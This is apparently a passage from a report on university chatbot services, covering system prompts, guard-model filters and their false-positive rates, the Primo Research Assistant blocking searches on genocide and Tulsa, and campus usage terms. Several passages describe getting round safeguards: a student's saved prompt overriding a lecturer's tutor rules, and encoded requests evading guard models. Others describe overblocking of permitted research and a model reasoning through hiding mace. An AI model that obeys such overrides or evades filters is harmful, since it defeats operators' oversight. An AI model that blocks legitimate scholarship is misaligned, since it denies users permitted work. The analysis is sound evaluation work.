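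A share button lets users pass on their chosen model, system prompt and settings as a link, without the conversation. GWDG's *Personas* explains how anyone can save a system prompt as a small file, publish it on the web and load it into Chat AI through a link. The ready-made personas include a translator, a support assistant and a snob who respects only royalty. A teacher could distribute a tutor this way without asking the computing centre, but students who can write their own prompts can also replace the teacher's.

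Duisburg-Essen adds that users can set the system prompt only for open-weight models, not for OpenAI's. This restriction is specific to Chat AI, since Karlsruhe attaches system prompts to GPT-5-mini and Aachen did the same with its Azure models. Users in Duisburg and Essen who switch to an OpenAI model for a better answer can no longer set the model's standing instructions.

Other services offer a more limited form of the same freedom. HWR Berlin's *User interface* (2026) explains that users can give each folder of chats its own system prompt, so that a recurring task always starts with the right instructions. UC Santa Barbara lets users set a prompt for one conversation and save it as a preset for later ones.

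Software may sometimes write the system prompt. Ahmed and colleagues mention agent systems in which other prompts generate or improve the system prompt, using a measure of whether the task succeeded. If nobody at the university reads the result, its model has standing instructions that nobody there has approved.

### Two prompts from Karlsruhe

KIT's *System prompts* (2026) contains complete templates for teachers to copy and adapt. They show what a university's teaching centre thinks a system prompt should contain, though they are not the Karlsruhe service's default.

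The general template has fields for a role, a target group and a list of permitted tasks. It instructs the model to be precise and friendly, quote exactly, admit uncertainty openly and ask at most two questions when a request is ambiguous. The model is also told to decline off-topic requests politely and suggest alternatives, and not to process personal data or disclose internal prompts. The template also calls for a note that the chatbot gives no legal or tax advice.

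Two adjacent lines of the template conflict. According to the first, the model should "prefer" the material provided, but according to the second it should rely "solely" on that material, so only the first allows it to answer a question that the lecture notes do not cover. KIT's list of mistakes includes contradictory instructions, so a teacher who follows the guide should delete one of these lines.

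The ban on processing personal data cannot work as written. The chat page sends the user's message to the model, including any names and diagnoses, before the ban can have any effect. The model can at most decline to discuss them. A warning beside the text box could help because users would see it before sending the message.

The template also has no guidance on offensive or violent sources. A historian who teaches with the RTLM transcript would have to add that students will be analysing propaganda and that quoting it does not imply approval. Otherwise, the model applies whatever caution the developer trained into it.

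Under KIT's template for a Socratic tutor, the model should ask what the student already understands, then lead the student towards the result with hints, counter-questions and partial steps. It must "never" give complete solutions to homework. But under a later passage, if a student simply demands the solution, the model should give short hints and invite the student to try the next step "before offering a complete solution". A model that follows this passage exactly can therefore give a persistent student the answer.

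The tutor template also gives the model no way to recognise homework unless the teacher uploads the problem sheet or describes it in the prompt. It does not specify when a student may see the solution, even after five attempts. Teachers would probably disagree about when to allow this, which is a good reason for them to decide it themselves.

KIT's guide tells teachers that a system prompt makes a chatbot predictable and ensures that it respects boundaries and ethical guidelines, but the tests of conflicting instructions do not support that much confidence. The guide gives better advice on testing, which is to try five to ten typical questions, note where the chatbot goes wrong and add more specific instructions. For a tutor, some of those questions should be written as if by a student who is in a hurry and does not want to learn.

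### A tutor, a default and a forgotten setting

Suppose a first-year programming course uses Open WebUI. The operator has given the general-purpose model a default prompt that asks for complete answers. The lecturer has built a course assistant on the same model and told it to give hints, not answers. One student, who also works in a laboratory, saved a sample prompt from UCSB's guide as an account-wide setting last term. The prompt tells the model to act as a reviewer of Python code and ends with "Always include a corrected version of the code." The student has forgotten this setting, opens the course assistant and pastes in a homework program that doesn't run.

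According to the current documentation, Open WebUI builds a single system message in a fixed order:

1. The prompt of the model that the user has selected.
2. The prompt of the folder, if the chat is in a folder that has one.
3. The prompt of the individual chat or, if the chat has none, the user's account-wide prompt.

The course assistant counts as the selected model, so the system message begins with the lecturer's instruction to give hints and ends with the student's request for corrected code. The operator's request for complete answers may be left out, because the documented order includes only one model prompt and the documentation does not make clear whether a custom model also carries its base model's prompt. An operator who puts anything important in the base model's prompt should check whether custom models include it.

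The order therefore determines which instructions the model receives, but not which one it follows. The student cannot delete or edit the lecturer's prompt, but the software has put the student's instruction in the same system message. The model is trained to prefer system text over user text, so the lecturer's instruction would have outranked the same request typed into the ordinary message box. Here, the two contradictory instructions have equal rank, and the student's comes last. The model may give hints, a corrected program, or hints followed by the program.

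Other descriptions of the same software imply different results. Open WebUI's *Understanding Settings* explains that an administrator's model settings take precedence over a user's personal ones, so the lecturer would expect hints. SUSE, which distributes the software, says in its manual *Setting the default system prompt* that the user's prompt overrides the model's, so the student would get the corrected program. The descriptions may apply to different versions. An operator can check a particular installation by giving each level a different harmless instruction, such as a word to include in every answer, and seeing which words appear.

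The lecturer can make the model more likely to follow the rule about solutions by adding that any later instructions come from students and do not change that rule. The operator can also withdraw users' permission to set a prompt for an individual chat, but this student's instruction came from the account settings and would remain. Neither measure helps if the student selects the general-purpose model from the menu, because the conversation then no longer includes the lecturer's prompt. The tutor is useful to students who want hints, but the lecturer cannot rely on it to stop students from getting solutions during an assessment.

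Users' words can also reach the system message in less obvious ways. Open WebUI lets administrators leave blanks in a prompt for users to fill in, such as a preferred name or language, and each blank accepts up to 20,000 characters. Chat AI's memory function adds earlier messages to the system prompt so that the model can refer to them. Both features blur the distinction between system and user messages that the developer trained the model to respect.

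### Whether users should see the prompt

Software developers often treat the system prompt as confidential. Corgea's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* reproduces an advisory that classifies ordinary users' access to administrators' prompts as a security flaw. A similar notice, Vulners' *Sharing models for others to use (read permission) also exposes model details*, concerns people who share a custom model but may not want its users to read the instructions.

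Some German universities have been more open. The university of applied sciences HAWK developed HAWKI, a chat page that other universities also use, and an update added an option to view and edit system prompts. GWDG publishes its recommended personas. KIT publishes its templates under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, although the general template includes an instruction for the chatbot to keep its prompt secret.

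Keeping a system prompt secret makes its instructions harder to get round, but a rule that works only while users don't know it will not last long among curious students. A better reason for secrecy is that a prompt may contain material students should not see, such as the hidden facts of a simulated patient. The teacher could keep that material confidential and still publish the rules for how the chatbot behaves.

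The case for publishing an operator's default prompt is stronger. An instruction to be brief or balanced affects every summary and literature review that people produce on the chat page. Researchers who report how a model answered need to know the standing instructions to describe their experiment properly, and colleagues elsewhere need them to repeat it. Publication also gives critics, or a committee that approves prompts, a definite text to discuss. The operator would need to publish dated versions, because the prompt may have changed since a researcher collected answers.

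### Requests that bypass the chat page

Münster's service, uniGPT, shows how little of a university's traffic may pass through its chat page. *UniGPT Revisited* (Radas, Risse and Vogl, 2026) analysed anonymised records from May 2024 to February 2026. The API became visible to researchers in September 2024, soon overtook the chat page and now accounts for more than 99% of use. The chat page has stayed at 1,000 to 2,000 requests a day, while the models on Münster's own hardware have handled as many as 1.66 million in a day.

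These are counts of requests, not people. A person typing may send 20 questions in an afternoon, while a script that classifies documents can send a million overnight. Most of the service's users at the university could therefore still be using the chat page, even though it accounts for a tiny share of the traffic.

At Münster, a rule that exists only in the chat page's system prompt covers fewer than one request in 100, and on the busiest days it would cover roughly one in 1,000. This is because researchers' programs connect directly to LiteLLM, the gateway software that checks keys and quotas and passes requests to the models. The chat page is another client of the same gateway, so instructions added on the page don't affect requests that arrive by other routes.

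Some of the API traffic comes from other chatbots. Radas and colleagues mention TutorAI, which answers questions about lectures, and Quin, which handles IT support. The university has also connected uniGPT to its learning platform, its website software and a translation tool. A student who asks TutorAI about a lecture is having a conversation, but it can appear in the records as programmatic use. The people who build each application write its instructions, so a careful prompt on the main chat page has no effect in the other applications.

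Münster could make the gateway add a prompt to every request, but at its scale this would take a lot of computation. A prompt of 300 tokens (words or word fragments) would add about 500 million tokens on a day with 1.66 million requests, although serving software can reuse some of this work when many requests begin with the same text.

The harm to research would be a stronger objection. One of Münster's psychology projects varies the personality that a model expresses, and a general instruction to be friendly and balanced would interfere with what it studies. Biologists use the service to annotate cell gene signatures, where instructions about tone would not help and could interfere. If the operator later reworded the prompt, results from before and after the change might not be comparable. Researchers who host a model to keep it unchanged would then also have to watch for changes in the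 prompt.

Blablador and Nebula can therefore reasonably leave their APIs more open, as long as nobody assumes the chat page's prompt applies to the whole service. An operator can put advice about tone, format and teaching style in the prompt of the page that needs it. A limit that applies to every user belongs at the gateway, where the operator can check permissions and refuse a request before it reaches a model.

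## Filters: what gets blocked, and at what cost to research

The gateway is also the natural place for a filter, which works separately from the model. When a model refuses a request, it writes the refusal itself, often with a reason, and the user can rephrase or object. When a filter blocks a request, the user usually gets an error or a fixed message, and the model may never receive it. Whoever runs the filter can loosen it or switch it off in minutes, which is not possible with a trained refusal.

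### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter checks the request before the model starts work, so blocking a request also saves the computing needed to answer it. An output filter checks the model's answer and can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. However, chat pages display an answer word by word, so a filter that waits for the full answer runs after the user has read most of it. The operator can hold the answer back until it has been checked, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or check it repeatedly as it grows. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls a filter "a tax on every request".

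A newer design avoids most of this extra computation. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a filter that reads the main model's internal computations as it writes an answer, instead of running a second model beside it. The filter added about 1 to 2% to the running time of a large model. Of the harmful answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. Because the filter needs access to the model's internals, a university can add one to a model it hosts but not to one it rents.

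Output filters also have to handle models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about hiding mace from airport security. The model declined in its final answer, but its reasoning had already described ways to do it. If the chat page displays the reasoning, a filter that checks only the final answer misses the harmful part.

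### How a guard model decides

The simplest filters look for forbidden words. Most current ones are guard models, usually small language models trained to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard receives the conversation with a fixed list of harm categories and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Each verdict comes with a probability, which can serve as a score. If a question about a murder in a novel scores 0.3 for violence, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and one of 0.2 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

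*PGuard* has a separate threshold for each category, and separate thresholds for requests and answers. The University of Amsterdam's two settings for hate depend on this kind of control.

The categories matter as much as the thresholds. One of NVIDIA's guard models has 23 categories, including "Profanity", "Needs Caution" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", any of which could cover a seminar reading. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models over 257,210 sentences that simpler filters had let through. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard put 22.8% of its flags under "Politically Sensitive Topics". A university that avoids Chinese chat models because of their political refusals could introduce similar restrictions by using a filter like Qwen3Guard.

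Some guard models let the operator write the rules. IBM's Granite Guardian takes a criterion in plain language and returns yes or no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a whole policy as its system prompt and reasons about it before returning a classification. This should suit universities, whose standards for acceptable content differ from a shopping site's.

The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its own test shows how hard such policies are to draft. It prohibits requests for hate and threats, as well as "harmful" depictions of them, but exempts sensitive topics that users raise for education, news or fiction. It correctly handles one of its own examples, a question about history's deadliest terrorist attacks. But one line would block the historian's RTLM transcript and another would allow it, so a university would have to add an exception for quoted sources.

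Guard models struggle with rules that have exceptions and conditions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with a written policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% once the researchers added exceptions and conditions. Checking one rule at a time raised the 2.0% to 42.3% but took much more computation.

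The test is stricter than a campus would need, since a filter only has to decide whether to block, and these policies averaged nearly 29 rules. The type of mistake is more worrying than the percentage. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, sometimes mistook statements the chatbot had quoted or denied for ones it endorsed. Historians, lawyers and literary scholars routinely quote things they do not endorse. A short policy with few exceptions is probably safer than a careful one that tries to anticipate every discipline.

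### How often filters are wrong

A filter can miss harmful text or block harmless text. Wu and colleagues measured both errors for 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. PolyGuard-8B was the most balanced on requests, missing 9.58% of the harmful ones and blocking 9.11% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard were more prone to missing harmful text, and Google's ShieldGemma to blocking harmless text.

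A medical test ranked the filters the other way round. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful requests, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. The two tests used different versions of the filters and different questions, so a computing centre that picked its filter from either ranking could easily get the opposite of what it wanted.

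False-positive rates on everyday requests are mostly lower. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) found that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) put Llama Guard's accuracy on harmless prompts at about 98%, whether it ran before or after the main model. *PGuard* flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of ordinary harmless requests, depending on the version, and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged more. So 2% is a fair assumption for ordinary use, though the real rate may be higher.

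Such an average hides large differences between subjects. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard blocked none of the harmless tasks in mathematics, science and programming. A general-purpose model used as the judge blocked between 17% and 54% of them. This is a good reason not to make a filter out of whatever model is already running.

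Certain words can also set off a filter. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on chatbots. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts when they contained one such word and 10.62% when they contained three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.65%. Criminologists, nurses and security researchers may therefore run into a filter every week that engineers never notice.

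Some published false-positive rates reflect the test set more than the filter. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged none of one set of harmless texts and 55% of another. The paper promotes a rival filter, but an earlier version of that filter flagged 47% of the second set. Since two independent filters each flagged about half of that set, some of its texts may have been wrongly labelled harmless.

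### Fifty harmful requests and eleven hundred harmless ones

Even a low error rate produces many wrong blocks when almost all requests are harmless. Münster's service handled up to 55,000 requests a day in 2024, according to Radas. Suppose 0.1% of them are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at Münster.

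If 55 of 55,000 requests are harmful, the filter blocks about 50 of them. It also blocks 2% of the 54,945 harmless requests, or about 1,100, so only 4% of the roughly 1,150 blocks are correct. In general, the proportion of correct blocks is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

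Each row below the first changes one of the assumed rates:

| Illustrative assumption | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% harmful, 90% caught, 2% wrongly blocked | 50 | 1,099 | 4% |
| All harmful requests caught | 55 | 1,099 | 5% |
| 5% of harmless requests blocked | 50 | 2,747 | 2% |
| 0.2% of harmless requests blocked | 50 | 110 | 31% |
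| 1% of requests harmful | 495 | 1,089 | 31% |
| 0.01% of requests harmful | 5 | 1,100 | 0.4% |

Catching every harmful request barely raises the share of blocks that are correct, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it sevenfold. For half the blocks to be correct under the first row's other assumptions, the filter could block no more than about one harmless request in 1,100.

A filter's blocks are more often correct on benchmarks than in ordinary use because benchmarks contain so much harmful material. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 57% of the prompts were unsafe, so more than 90% of PolyGuard's blocks were correct. If PolyGuard had the same error rates at Münster, and one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 1% of its blocks would be correct.

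Filtering may still be justified despite this calculation, since preventing one serious harm could be worth 20 people having to rephrase a question. But counting all 50 stopped requests overstates the benefit, because the model would have refused some of them anyway and people can rephrase harmful questions too.

The errors are also unevenly distributed. Suppose a political scientist's script sends 100,000 news reports through the API for classification, and the filter rejects 2% of them. The missing reports will probably be the most violent ones, which biases the results if the script skips errors without recording them. At the same illustrative rates, a filter would wrongly block about 33,000 requests a day at Münster's later peak of 1.66 million.

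### The Primo Research Assistant

Ex Libris, owned by the information company Clarivate, sells the library search services Primo and Summon. Both have an AI feature, Research Assistant, which sends the user's question to an OpenAI model that turns it into a database query. The software retrieves articles and chooses five, and the model summarises their abstracts. The Primo version was released on 9 September 2024, according to *Primo VE Research Assistant*, a page from the Illinois library consortium CARLI. The Summon version followed in March 2025.

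Within a week, librarians reported errors for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre", two names for the 1921 attack in which a white mob destroyed a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Jay Singley, who works in the library of a North Carolina school for science and mathematics, then tested the Summon version systematically in March and April. Singley's *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question* lists other searches that failed, including the Rwandan and Armenian genocides, "Genocide in Palestine", "History of genocides", lynching in several wordings, "Gaza war", "january 6" and COVID-19. The list contains only failures, so it gives no overall failure rate.

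Singley also searched for the documentary *No Other Land*, made by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Searches for most of its directors' names returned errors, and one returned partial and inaccurate results. Singley left open whether a filter caused these results or the index held too little about the film.

Ex Libris replied that the errors came from safeguards at its AI service provider and were "not something the Primo or Summon applications control". It suggested searching for "tulsa black wall street" instead, which helps only users who already know the district's nickname. The question goes to the model before the search begins, so a block at that point prevents the search even when relevant books and articles exist. Singley expected that a student who saw the error would change topic without telling anyone. The prediction is believable because the error message did not indicate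 that a filter had blocked the question.

McKissock (2025), in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, and other librarians reported that the provider's filter was the one in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* acknowledges that the filters were sometimes over-sensitive and says the company adjusted its settings. Searches on genocide and civil rights history then worked, while requests for instructions on building weapons stayed blocked. Presumably the library applications could not control the filter, but Clarivate could, through its arrangement with Microsoft. The libraries had no such arrangement.

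The filter may not have caused every later failure. Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* reports that when Primo was retested on 24 September 2025, "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still failed, but "War in Gaza" and "genocide in Palestine" worked. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* says a question needs at least two words and ten characters, and shorter ones produce the same error message. "Gaza War" has eight characters, which is below the minimum, while "War in Gaza" has eleven.

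The library of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, gives "massacre" and "Gaza War" as examples of filtered words, but both are also short enough to break the length rule. That rule cannot explain why "Armenian genocide" and "Tulsa race massacre" were blocked. Librarians had to experiment to tell filtered words from short input because the software gave the same message for both.

Libraries could do little except warn people. University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* tells users that the tool may filter out sensitive topics, and advises them to start again with a clearer question. This is sensible advice for a badly worded question, but the tool may still block a clear question about a sensitive topic such as a massacre.

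By hosting its own model, a university can avoid the kind of filter found in Primo, a vendor's product whose filter settings belong to the vendor's own supplier. The Primo case does not show how a university's own model behaves, however, and hosting also removes the filter that would have come with the service. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models available through an API include some built-in safety measures, such as input and output filters, while people who deploy open models have to assemble their own. A computing centre that installs a model and does nothing more has therefore decided to run it without added filters, perhaps without discussing it.

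### Which campus services say what they filter

The University of Amsterdam publishes its filter's settings for each category, and few other campus services publish anything comparable. Radas lists the components of Münster's service in 2024, including the chat page, the serving software and the database, but does not mention a filter. Ahmed and colleagues say a dependable service needs guardrails, but do not describe any in their accounts of Nebula, TULIP and Blablador.

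These services may still have filters. A slide may leave out a component, and an operator may keep quiet about a filter so that people don't try to get round it. But a researcher at one of these institutions may be unable to tell whether a request failed because of a filter, a refusal by the model or a software fault. Publishing the filter's categories and thresholds, as Amsterdam does, would answer most of that question and reveal little that a determined user couldn't find by trial and error.

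### Reasons to filter anyway

Singley's library, part of a state university system, serves high-school students, and many first-year students elsewhere are barely 18. A university takes on more responsibility when it recommends a service to all of them than when an adult researcher chooses to download a model.

Self-harm is probably the strongest case for automatic checking. A student in crisis may write to a chatbot at night, and even a model that usually responds well may respond badly. A filter can detect such a message, and it should show the counselling service's number rather than just return an error.

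A filter can block dangerous instructions when the model fails to refuse a request for them. This matters more if a research group asks the computing centre to host a model without refusals, such as the altered versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4 that Wu and colleagues used. But filters work least well against the most knowledgeable users. When users disguised their requests with a simple cipher or encoding, even the best guard models largely failed to recognise harmful answers.

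Expert questions are also hard to filter. *PGuard* reports results on two tests of hazardous biology, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on a measure that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms. One version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.95 on the first test and 0.09 on the second, which asks technical knowledge questions. A filter strict enough to catch those questions would probably block much of a virology course.

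There are also legal reasons to filter. François and colleagues note that the law on child sexual abuse material and on copyright can require technical controls on a system's inputs and outputs. Ahmed and colleagues found it unclear whether the developer, the operator, the institution or the user is responsible when someone misuses a self-hosted model. A university that had considered a filter and limited it for stated reasons would be in a better position than one that had never thought about it.

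These reasons support a narrow filter better than a broad one. Child sexual abuse material, instructions for weapons and messages about suicide are serious enough to justify some false alarms, but at a university, profanity, politics and "unethical" content are not. Each extra category also adds more false alarms.

### Warnings, second checks and separate settings

The easiest improvement is an error message that shows that a filter blocked the request and includes the category and a contact. The student from Singley's example would then have no reason to conclude that the topic is unsuitable, and users could report mistakes to the operator.

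Instead of blocking material, a service can warn users that it may be disturbing and let them decide whether to continue. This suits violent history or medical images, but not instructions for making a nerve agent. Warnings can also be wrong, though a wrong warning is less of an obstacle than a block. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models too readily associate "restricted" books with sexual content. Many of the books that people try to remove from American libraries deal with racial history, so a warning based on that association could mislead a student about why someone objected to a book.

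A university could also have a fast filter flag requests and a slower, more capable model check only those. *PGuard* supports this arrangement. In the Münster example, the second model would check about 1,150 requests a day instead of 55,000. If it confirmed 90% of the harmful ones and released 90% of the harmless ones, again as an illustration, 45 harmful and 110 harmless requests would stay blocked, and the share of correct blocks would rise from 4% to 29%. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, and both might flag the RTLM transcript for much the same reason.

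The same software can report flagged requests without blocking them. An operator could run a new filter this way for a month and test it on texts from law, medicine and history before letting it block anything, but a record of flagged requests would raise privacy questions.

Research that regularly involves extremist, violent or medical material may need separate settings. Ahmed and colleagues report that Blablador already gives industrial and academic users different logins with different models. A gateway could treat filters similarly, so that a project's API key has looser filters or none. They also warn that separating users creates parallel systems that someone has to maintain. Someone would also have to approve each project. A research group that will study extremist forums for two years can wait a few weeks for an exemption, but a student who needs a quick answer to a question about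 Rwanda has to use the default settings.

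## Usage terms and warnings: what users are told and who carries the risk

Unlike a filter, which blocks a request whether or not the user knows the rules, usage terms depend on people to follow and enforce them, and many users accept them without reading. But a university can suspend someone for breaking a rule that no software enforces. The terms also set out in advance who is supposed to pay when an answer causes harm.

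### A ban that covers the transcript

The University of California, San Diego offers its employees and students a chatbot called TritonGPT. The *TritonGPT Terms of Use*, effective 3 June 2025, forbid users to enter material that is "violent, hateful, inflammatory, or otherwise objectionable". Read literally, the terms exclude the historian's RTLM transcript, which historians study because it is violent, hateful and inflammatory. The terms contain no exception for research or teaching.

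Another item on the same list covers material that "promotes" violence or discrimination, and a historian could argue that analysing propaganda does not promote it. That defence fails against the first item, which applies to anything that *is* violent or hateful, whatever the user's purpose. The first item would also exclude a murder judgment that a law student wants summarised, a sociologist's sample of abusive posts and much of *Titus Andronicus*.

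The wording would suit a website's comment section, where other visitors see what a user posts, but a chatbot conversation has no other visitors. UC San Diego seems very unlikely to suspend a historian over the transcript, but a cautious doctoral student who reads the terms may drop the idea, while a colleague who never read them carries on.

UC San Diego's revised terms of 31 October 2025 keep the ban. They remove a contradiction in the June text, which offered TritonGPT to students for "personal use" and then excluded personal use a few lines later. They also add that the chatbot's answers are not official statements of the Regents, the university's governing board. Whoever revised the terms evidently considered the risk to the university and saw no problem with the list of forbidden material.

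### German terms, from broad to narrow

GWDG's *Terms of use* for Chat AI apply to both input and output. They forbid content that promotes violence or hate speech, and the broadcast certainly did that. Whether the historian breaks the rule depends on whether "promotes" describes the text or what the user does with it. The only academic exception is for sexually explicit content with an educational or scientific purpose. This weakens the historian's position, because a strict reader could infer that research does not excuse the other kinds of forbidden content.

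GWDG's *Terms of Use for Image-AI*, which govern its image generator, have a better clause. They contain a similar list, but researchers can agree exceptions with GWDG in writing for a specific purpose. Chat AI's terms have no such clause, although scholars probably need to analyse hateful text more often than to generate hateful pictures.

The *Usage Policy* of ScaDS.AI, an AI research centre, covers the chatbot that the centre provides for TU Dresden. Its list of forbidden content matches the image generator's almost item for item, including the only exception, which is for sexual material. Either one institution copied the other or both used the same template, so rules drafted at one computing centre may now bind users in several cities.

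The University of Münster's *Terms of Use for the "UniGPT" Service* are narrower. They prohibit "intentionally generating or distributing" racist or incendiary content, or content that promotes, glorifies or threatens violence. Pasting in a transcript neither generates nor distributes such content, though asking the model to quote the transcript's worst passages might count as generating it.

The word "intentionally" also protects a user who asks an innocent question and receives a racist answer. Chat AI's users lack this protection. Their terms forbid generating misleading content, yet GWDG warns in its privacy notice that answers may be completely incorrect or contain unlawful content. Read literally, the terms put a user in breach if the model invents a reference.

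Justus Liebig University Giessen's *Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit only unlawful content, so they do not restrict ordinary historical research. However, they make users responsible for complying with the separate terms of GWDG, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A historian in Giessen who picks a model from GWDG must therefore also follow GWDG's longer list of prohibitions.

Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Terms of Use KI-Toolbox*, updated on 11 November 2026, contain hardly any rules about content. They prohibit deepfakes and other manipulative material without proper labelling or authorisation, but otherwise mainly set out which data users may enter into which model. The institute's general IT regulations still apply, as they do to email. Karlsruhe's terms suggest that a public university has little practical need to forbid scholars from entering lawful material, and whether it may do so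 at all is a question of academic freedom.

### Users, purposes and sanctions

The six chatbots differ less in whom they admit than in what happens to a user who breaks the rules:

| Service | Permitted users | Excluded purposes | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | Employees and students | Personal or commercial use; coursework for credit without the instructor's permission | Suspension for any reason, without notice |
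| GWDG, Chat AI | Holders of an Academic Cloud account | Tracking people without consent; spam and malware | Suspension for a breach, a legal need or a risk to others, usually with notice and a chance to appeal |
| ScaDS.AI | Holders of a TU Dresden account | Much the same as GWDG | Much the same as GWDG |
| University of Münster | Students, staff and researchers | Anything not directly related to work, study, teaching or research | Blocking of the account; no stated procedure |
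| Justus Liebig University Giessen | Members and associates | Private use; automated decisions with serious effects on people | Immediate suspension on reasonable suspicion, with reasons, until the suspicion is cleared |
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | Employees, students, guests and partners | Private use; examinations without permission | Those in the general IT regulations |

The procedure for excluding users matters to researchers whose scripts depend on the service, since losing access for three weeks can make them miss a conference deadline. Giessen's rule is the fairest of the six on this point, and Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences has a similar one. GWDG is inconsistent, because it normally gives Chat AI users notice but may exclude users of the image generator at any time, without notice and for any reason.

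UC San Diego can also change its terms without notice and treats continued use as agreement. A user who accepted them in June would have had to check the date at the bottom of the page to discover the October version. The five German texts in the table contain no such clause, though the universities can still change them, as Karlsruhe did in November.

### Warnings in place of bans

Other services forbid very little and warn instead. UCSB tells users that output may be "inaccurate, biased, or harmful" and that they are responsible for verifying it and for how they use it. In its *Acceptable Use Guidelines*, Clemson University limits its service to research and education and asks users to check citations, calculations and code, but lists no forbidden topics.

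The University of Central Oklahoma's *BuddyGPT* describes the university's service for researchers as a pilot with "only limited safety measures" that may generate offensive content. Users must not use it for illegal, harmful or violent purposes. This rule concerns the user's intent, so the historian can paste in the transcript without worry. The Helmholtz Association's *BLABLADOR* page warns more bluntly that the Jülich service is an evaluation server and is not ready for production use.

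Most of these warnings are too general to change what anyone does. Central Michigan University's *ChatChippity(beta)* (2025) is more useful because it tells users that the university has added no guardrails of its own, and that the models will generally refuse topics that are sensitive or illegal for the government or culture of the company that made them. A student who gets a refusal can then tell that the university did not cause it. The page would be more useful if it also mentioned that the default model, Qwen3, comes from a Chinese company.

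Central Michigan also tells people not to treat the model's answers as the university's views, any more than they would ask a screwdriver from a campus closet about politics. The comparison works for authorship but less well for bias, because a model, unlike a screwdriver, can favour one side on issues such as Taiwan.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Suppose the model tells the historian that a living journalist called for murder on RTLM, when the transcript names someone else, and the historian publishes the claim. All of these services leave checking to the user. That is reasonable here, since the historian has the transcript and the operator does not know what the historian will publish.

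The terms differ in how much liability they exclude. UC San Diego accepts no liability for damages of any kind. Virginia Tech offers its chatbot "as is" and at the user's own risk. It also requires users to comply with the terms of every hosted model, which include licences from OpenAI, Z.AI and DeepSeek and a non-commercial licence for the image model. Münster and ScaDS.AI remain liable for damage caused intentionally or through gross negligence, probably because German law restricts how much liability standard terms can exclude.

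ScaDS.AI justifies its exclusion on the grounds that it has no technical means of intervening in the models' answers that would rule out damage. This is true, since no filter could do that, but it is a weaker excuse than it appears because an operator can still reduce damage. ScaDS.AI also warns that answers may contain copyrighted or patented material and recommends against reusing them directly. The advice is legally prudent, but many people use a chatbot to get text they can reuse.

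The journalist has accepted none of these terms and can still make a claim against the university. Indemnity clauses are meant for such claims. Münster requires each user to cover claims that others bring against the university because of that user's unlawful or abusive behaviour. Users pay for damage to the university itself only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, but the indemnity has no such threshold. Few students could pay a large claim, so the university would probably bear most of the cost whatever its terms.

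GWDG asks organisations that misuse Chat AI or violate its terms to indemnify it. A university that offers the service to its members may therefore have to reimburse GWDG and then try to recover the money from a student. The University of Bremen (2025) reminds its members that they are still personally responsible for what they enter into GWDG's platform and what they do with the output.

The image generator's terms go furthest in distancing the operator, describing GWDG as technical, automatic and passive towards the content users contribute. This description fits GWDG poorly, because it chose the model and runs the computation that produces the picture. It would be a fair description of a company that stores other people's files.

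### Which rules an operator can enforce

Karlsruhe's software enforces several rules without anyone reading a conversation. Outsiders cannot log in. Each user can spend $5 a month on external models, then gets an error message but can still use the local models. Per-user limits on requests and text stop one person from monopolising the local hardware.

Central Oklahoma relies on users to follow a rule that software could enforce. The state has banned DeepSeek on its devices, and the BuddyGPT page tells users not to select any DeepSeek model within the service. The operator could remove any such model from the menu, and if there is none, the instruction is unnecessary. The university does screen users, since an administrator approves each account after reading a short description of the intended use.

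Content rules are harder to enforce because a person or a filter has to examine what users write. Karlsruhe states that it does not review inputs or outputs. GWDG does not keep conversations with its own models, so it could hardly find out afterwards whether a user had entered hate speech unless the user published the result or someone complained. UC San Diego, which has the broadest ban on content, could check for breaches. According to its *TritonGPT* documentation, it keeps chat records for 90 days after a conversation's last activity unless the user deletes them sooner.

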